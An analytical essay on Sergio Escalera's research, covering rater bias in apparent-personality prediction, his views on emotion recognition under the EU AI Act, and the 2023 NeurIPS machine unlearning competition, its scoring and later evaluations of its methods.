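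In *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019), Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues used neural networks to estimate a person's facial expression, attractiveness, age, gender and ethnicity. They then added these estimates one at a time to a system that predicted personality from images. They reasoned that if an estimate improved the predictions, that attribute was probably influencing the raters. The first author was a master's student, and Escalera was listed last of four.

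Facial expression helped most among the five, with an average score of 0.9152, followed by attractiveness with 0.9148. Gender helped a little, and ethnicity made the average slightly worse. Sound from the first half of the clip helped more than any of the five (0.9160), and the best combination reached 0.9167. These differences are tiny, and they can't show that ethnicity had no influence on the raters. The images already show much about a person's ethnicity and gender, so a separate estimate of either may add nothing even if it strongly influenced the ratings.

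The average ratings for each group are more informative.

| Group | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Asian women | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Caucasian men | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Caucasian women | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| African American men | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
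| African American women | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

African American women scored worse than Caucasian women on every trait. The gap in openness, 0.08, is more than half the standard deviation within either group. Caucasians appeared in 86 percent of the clips, African Americans in 11 percent and Asians in 3 percent, so the figures for Asians are the least certain.

People with high ratings for any trait except neuroticism also tended to have higher attractiveness estimates. This finding calls for caution because the network learned attractiveness from 4,000 Asian and 1,500 Caucasian faces, with none labeled African American, and the raters were volunteers aged 18 to 27. Ages were also estimated, and the results suggest that viewers find people less open and extraverted from about their mid-thirties, but more conscientious the older they look.

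None of this proves how much of each gap is prejudice. The people in the clips may have behaved differently, and the researchers had no measure of those people's real personalities and no information about the raters. Pérez Principi and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also say they did not set out to detect bias automatically, but used its influence to improve the predictions. Using bias this way works because, as in the age contests, a system scores better the more closely it copies the raters, including their prejudices.

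Face recognition doesn't have this problem, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In 2020 Escalera led the team that organized a face recognition challenge for the European Conference on Computer Vision. The organizers measured the entries' accuracy and their bias by gender and skin color. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC, 2021) describes equal accuracy for all groups as necessary but not sufficient for legitimate use of the technology.

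### What he says such systems should not do

In 2021 the journalist Xavier Duran interviewed Escalera about emotion recognition for the Catalan news site 324.cat. The CVC's English summary, *The ethical issues and limitations of AI technologies to detect emotional states*, mostly paraphrases him. He holds that nobody should use such systems for decisions that affect people's lives or equal opportunities, because they are not accurate enough and can be biased. They can support a professional but should not make the decision. Developers also need the expertise of psychologists and neurologists, since a person's emotional state depends on many psychological variables.

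The CVC quotes him as saying, "We are a long way from being able to analyze complex mental stages," presumably meaning mental states. He wants developers to ask whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, whether it really helps professionals and whether it discriminates. He does not reject the technology, and the summary lists rehabilitation, sports performance, fall detection, support for diagnosing mental illness and active aging as useful applications. The CVC has projects on all of them.

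The summary lists personnel selection among the fields where companies already use emotion recognition. Four years earlier, Escalera had helped organize a contest in predicting job interview invitations, which affect equal opportunities.

The case against the contest is strong. The organizers told raters to act as recruiters and described a recruiter who "needs an explanation for the recommendations made by a machine". The contest was part of a larger project on "speed interviews", which aimed to help recruiters and candidates with automatic recommendations. The people in the clips had not applied for any job, and nobody checked whether those with high scores would have been good at one. The organizers then released the data and encouraged teams to share their code, which made it easier for anyone to build the kind of tool Escalera later warned about.

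In the organizers' defense, recruiters were judging people by their faces long before computers could, and they rarely explain or notice it. A model of those judgments could expose them. Escalante and colleagues make this argument in a section headed "A word of caution". They reject a system that denies someone an interview because of their face, and want one that can "explain why the biased human assessor denied the job interview". The team called the traits "apparent" throughout, made explanation half of the contest and published the racial and gender gaps in its own data. The 2017 review suggests another harmless use, teaching young people to present themselves better. On this reading, the interview repeats a position Escalera had already put his name to in 2018.

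His stated views are consistent, but the contest was poorly designed for them. A tool for exposing biased recruiters has to separate prejudice from good reasons, for instance by comparing equally qualified people who differ in race. The contest collected no data on qualifications. Its first stage scored systems only on agreement with the raters, and the jury in the second stage had no criteria concerning fairness. The distinction between supporting a decision and making it is also weaker than it sounds. If a recruiter has 500 applications and watches only the system's 50 top-ranked videos, the system has in effect rejected the other 450.

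In a 2018 survey, Jacques Junior, Escalera and colleagues wrote that a program able to profile someone's psychology in seconds could have wide uses, including in business. They added that people will trust such programs only if they are transparent and explainable, and called the proper limit of the technology a "still open question". By 2021 Escalera was drawing at least one limit, at decisions about people's lives and opportunities. His University of Barcelona page lists "inclusive, transparent, and fair affective computing" among his interests. Affective computing is the study of systems that recognize or simulate emotion.

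The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines from that month extend it to job candidates. A tool that scored only apparent conscientiousness would probably not be banned, because conscientiousness is a personality trait, not an emotion. The Act would still classify the tool as high-risk and require human oversight if it were used to evaluate job candidates.

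In practice, personality prediction and emotion recognition are hard to separate. BU-NKU's winning system used a network trained to recognize facial emotions, and the 2019 system estimated emotions explicitly before predicting personality. An employer who used the 2019 system on candidates would very likely break the law. The contest would still be legal because the Act exempts systems that researchers build solely for science. Rehabilitation and fall detection, which Escalera supports, are also mostly outside the ban.

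## The 2023 machine unlearning competition and the work that followed

In 2023 Escalera helped organize a NeurIPS competition on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. The competition's website presents the field as a response to privacy laws in the EU and Canada that give people a "right to be forgotten". Deleting someone's photos from a company's database doesn't change a model already trained on them. Large models memorize details of their training data, and membership inference can sometimes reveal from a model's outputs whether a particular photo was in that data. *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023) mentions other uses, such as removing the influence of mislabeled, outdated or manipulated data.

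The surest way to make a model unlearn data is to delete the data and train a new model on what remains. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and developers may have to repeat it as new deletion requests arrive. They can reduce the computation by training several smaller models on separate parts of the data and retraining only those a request affects. But a batch of requests may affect all of them, and the combined model may be less accurate. The competition was for approximate methods, which adjust the existing model. An ideal method would take the forget set (the examples to unlearn) and the retain set (all the others) and produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone.

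In the competition, models retrained without the forget set still put 85.6 percent of its faces in the right age group, because they had learned from other faces. A model that got all of those faces wrong would make them stand out.

### Escalera's part

The main account of the competition is *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). The lead author, Eleni Triantafillou, is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Escalera is twelfth of fifteen authors and lists ChaLearn, the University of Barcelona and the CVC as his affiliations. The paper has no statement of who did what. The 2023 announcement names 14 organizers, with Escalera second to last, and marks only Triantafillou and Fabian Pedregosa, also of Google DeepMind, as equal contributors.

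Triantafillou's biography on the Unlearning Challenge website mentions two papers on unlearning from that year and experience in designing evaluations. Escalera's mentions the challenges he had organized, his work on CodaLab and an interest in the privacy side of membership inference and unlearning. He probably contributed more to running the competition than to its mathematics, but this is a guess based on the biographies.

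The competition used CASIA-SURF, a dataset of face images made for research on anti-spoofing, which means distinguishing a live face from a fake one such as a photograph. Escalera is sixth of eight authors on the 2020 paper about the dataset. Jun Wan, who led the LAP series' later gesture contests, is another author of that paper and also helped organize the unlearning competition.

### The task

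The organizers trained a neural network to sort the faces into ten age groups. It got 98.98 percent of the training images right and 96.43 percent of the test images. They then chose some of the people and put all of their images, about 2 percent of the training set, in the forget set. Teams had to write a program that produced an unlearned network from the trained network, the forget set and the retain set.

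The program could take no more than about 20 percent of the time needed for retraining. In practice, it had to unlearn 512 times within eight hours, or once every 56 seconds. Teams practiced on synthetic faces and never had access to the real ones. As in the LAP contests, the public leaderboard did not decide the winners. The organizers awarded the prizes after splitting the people into new forget and retain sets.

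All the images to be forgotten came from two of the ten age groups, the vast majority from the most common one, so the task was narrower than forgetting users in general.

The organizers had planned to start in mid-July. At the end of that month, Pedregosa (2023) wrote *An update on the start date of the competition*, blaming the delay on unspecified legal issues. The competition ran on Kaggle from September 11 to November 30, 2023, and drew 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams. The 1,338 participants came from 72 countries, and 500 of them had never entered a Kaggle competition before.

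### How the score works

Training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting weights and the order of the images, so the same data produces a slightly different model each time. The organizers therefore compared a whole population of unlearned models with a population of retrained ones. Their definition of success comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. For every set R of possible models, it requires that

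Pr(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(unlearned model is in R) + δ

and that the same holds with "retrained" and "unlearned" swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two populations apart. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.69, for example, no outcome can be more than twice as likely for one kind of model as for the other.

Nobody knows how to calculate ε for a typical deep network, so the organizers estimated it by attacking the models. They fed one forgotten photo to 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones and recorded the confidence each assigned to the correct age group. Each attack was a simple rule for guessing which kind of model produced a given confidence, such as "anything above this threshold comes from an unlearned model". Other rules depended on whether the confidence fell between two thresholds. The organizers tried many thresholds and kept the most successful rule.

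Suppose that rule mistakes a share a of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share b of the retrained models for unlearned ones. The estimate for the photo is then the larger of

ln((1 − δ − a) / b) and ln((1 − δ − b) / a)

With δ = 0, an attack that does no better than random guessing has error rates of 0.5, which give an ε of 0. Error rates of 0.4 give an ε of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Error rates of 0.1 give ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which means the attack usually succeeds and the unlearning has largely failed.

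The organizers sorted the photos by ε into bins 0.5 wide, with each bin worth half the points of the bin below it. A photo with an ε of 2.2 is four bins above one with an ε of 0.41, so it earns one sixteenth as many points. The forgetting score is the average over all the forgotten photos. To get the final score, the organizers multiplied the forgetting score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's on the retain set, then by the same ratio on the test set. A model that is 95 percent as accurate as the retrained one on both sets keeps about 90 percent of its points.

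A high score means only that these attacks failed, since a better attack might find a larger ε. The average can also hide serious failures. Some photos had an ε near the maximum under nearly all of the twelve methods the organizers later analyzed. The organizers had considered scoring each method by its worst photo, but many methods looked alike on that measure. The average is a sensible way to rank teams, but a good average doesn't protect people whose photos are among the hard ones.

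The test also requires a lot of computation. The contest used 512 retrained models, and the most thorough version in the later paper used 20,480, in 20 repetitions of 1,024 models each. Triantafillou and her colleagues concede that if every deletion required such a test, approximate unlearning would be pointless, because retraining once would take less computation. The test is worth running only if an unlearning method that passes once can be trusted to remove other people's data, or to work on another dataset.

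### What the entries achieved

Most of the leading entries first erased information from the model and then repaired it. The winning team, fanchuan, first trained the model toward giving every age group the same probability for the forgotten faces. The team then alternated between contrasting those faces with retained ones and ordinary training on the retain set. The runners-up, from Kookmin University, reset 30 percent of the weights in the network's convolutional layers (the ones that detect visual patterns), choosing those that mattered least to a trial round of unlearning. Seif Eddine Achour, who came third, added random noise to these layers. Sebastian Oleszko, who came fourth, reset 99 percent of the network's weights, keeping only the largest.

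Achour's and Oleszko's methods do not use the forget set. They damage the whole model, then rely on the repair phase to restore everything except the forgotten data, much like a shortened version of retraining.

Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with five published methods. Several entries beat the published methods on both forgetting and the final score. Oleszko's entry had the best forgetting score but took the largest penalty for lost accuracy, as expected from resetting 99 percent of the weights.

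The comparison also casts doubt on the most common measure in earlier research, the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. Methods with similar gaps often had very different forgetting scores. Two models can classify the same number of faces correctly but differ in their confidence in each prediction, and an attacker can exploit that difference.

The organizers then tried the methods on handwritten letters and digits from many different writers. Only some entries still beat the published methods. Oleszko's was by far the best when used without changes. None of the 27 combinations of settings the organizers tried worked for fanchuan's method. Random relabeling, a published method that trains the model on wrong labels for the examples to be forgotten and then repairs it, beat some of the top entries. More tuning might have changed this ranking.

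The organizers gave two further reasons to qualify the claim of progress. First, the teams had spent weeks improving their results on this particular score, whereas the published methods were built for other purposes. The organizers tried to compensate by tuning the published methods on the same score, but they tested only a few dozen settings per method, which is little compared with the work of more than a thousand teams. Second, the contest saved computation by starting all 512 unlearning runs from a single trained model. This made fanchuan's forgetting score too low, probably because that method adds no noise of its own and so produces less varied models. Fanchuan still won, and the versions of the test that used more computation all produced the same ranking as one another.

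### Later tests of the winning methods

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods, including seven from the competition, on five image datasets. It used two types of network on four datasets and one on the fifth, which made nine settings, and tuned every method with 300 trials. In each setting, it sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups by how closely the unlearned model matched a retrained one in accuracy, and separately by how well it resisted a membership attack. The table shows how often each method was in the best group.

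| Contest place | Method | Accuracy close to retraining | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrast forgotten and retained images | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| 2 | Reset weights with small gradients | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 3 | Add noise | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Reset the smallest weights | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 5 | Transpose the filters | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 6 | Reset two layers, then imitate the original model | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
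| 7 | Reset the last layer, then add noise repeatedly | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| – | Only keep training on the retain set | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The contest's winner had the weakest record of the seven against the attack. The fifth-placed entry was one of the two best, although Triantafillou and her colleagues had left it out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it. It transposes the weights in the convolutional layers, which scrambles them, and then trains on the retain set. On average it was 10.6 times as fast as retraining.

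Cadet and colleagues recommend this method and the second-placed one. They say the second-placed method does consistently better than the others on all measures, but their own figures don't support that. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut one network's test accuracy to 38 percent, compared with 55 percent for retraining. In all nine settings, some other method offered a better combination of accuracy and resistance.

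Plain further training also did surprisingly well, given that it had the lowest forgetting score in the organizers' analysis. Tuning may explain part of the difference, and the choice of attack probably matters too. Cadet and colleagues based their main ranking on one general attack for all images, while the competition used attacks tailored to each photo. In a separate 2024 paper, Triantafillou, Jamie Hayes and others had shown that tailored attacks are much stronger, and that weaker ones had made unlearning look more private than it was. Cadet and colleagues also ran a tailored attack on their leading methods, using one dataset, and the two they favored held up. They warn that stronger attacks may still change the results.

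### Escalera's own papers on unlearning

Escalera is fourth of six authors on *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (Pujol Vidal, Johansen et al., 2024), which criticizes the competition's score as "resource-intensive and often unfeasible" and points out that it was designed mainly for classification. The team, most of whom worked at Aalborg University, trained a network to count people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in thermal images of a harbor front, then tried to make it stop counting people. They adapted three of their methods from Achour's and Oleszko's entries.

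The unlearning worked as measured by counting accuracy, but the team concludes that traces of the unlearned patterns remained. The unlearned networks had an average error of between 0.57 and 0.61 in counting the remaining objects, compared with 0.55 for a network retrained from scratch. The team also made heatmaps of the parts of each image that influenced the count. The share of the heatmaps' intensity that fell on people was 0.40 percent in the original network, 0.12 percent after retraining, 0.20 percent after adding noise and 0.28 percent after plain further training.

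This is weak evidence. In every network, less than 1 percent of the heatmap intensity fell on people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles together. These objects are small in the images, but the heatmaps still mostly highlight the background. Pujol Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far to trust such heatmaps.

Their unlearning task also differed from the competition's. They changed the labels to leave people out of the count, then continued training on the same images. The network lost the ability to count people, but pictures of them stayed in its training data. That might satisfy a regulator who objects to counting people, but not a person who wants their own images removed.

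In 2025 Escalera and three Aalborg colleagues studied unlearning in models that connect images with text. These models represent pictures and captions as points in a shared space, with matching ones close together. Most use ordinary flat (Euclidean) space, but one called MERU uses hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the center. This suits hierarchies in which one general idea, such as "animal", branches into many specific ones. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing unlearning method to MERU. It reports that unlearning in flat space only disconnected a concept's pictures from its words, while unlearning in hyperbolic space rearranged the hierarchy.

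The paper appeared at a CVPR workshop, with Àlex Pujol Vidal again as first author and Escalera as the last of four. Aalborg University also lists a 2025 poster by the same four people, *Hyperbolic Contrastive Unlearning*, which presumably presents the same work.

### Testing unlearning in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether unlearning has succeeded. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, cite the competition as a precedent for using retrained models as the standard, and apply that standard to models that answer questions about images. They found that many tests are flawed before any unlearning starts. One popular benchmark has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts about half of the "forgotten" questions in the retain set as well, and the model keeps learning from them.

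After fixing such faults, the team tested 234 unlearned models, of which 170 kept acceptable accuracy on the retained questions. Of those 170, 78 percent were closer to the retrained model than the original model was in accuracy on forgotten and retained questions, but 94 percent were further from it in internal activity. Success against a membership attack was a poor indicator of how closely a model's accuracy matched the retrained model's. In a separate test with reordered answer options, unlearned models still answered 25 percent of the forgotten science questions correctly, compared with 6 percent for the retrained model. All the models came from one family, so the exact percentages may not hold for others.

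The competition's score could not have detected the internal differences, because it used only the models' confidence in the right answer. Its organizers defended this choice by citing earlier research in which access to a model's internals did not always help an attacker. That defense is reasonable if the main concern is what outsiders can learn from a model's answers, but it is less reassuring when the company running the model must also prove that it deleted the data. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that auditors should compare a model's internal representations before and after unlearning, since a provider can manipulate the model's answers.
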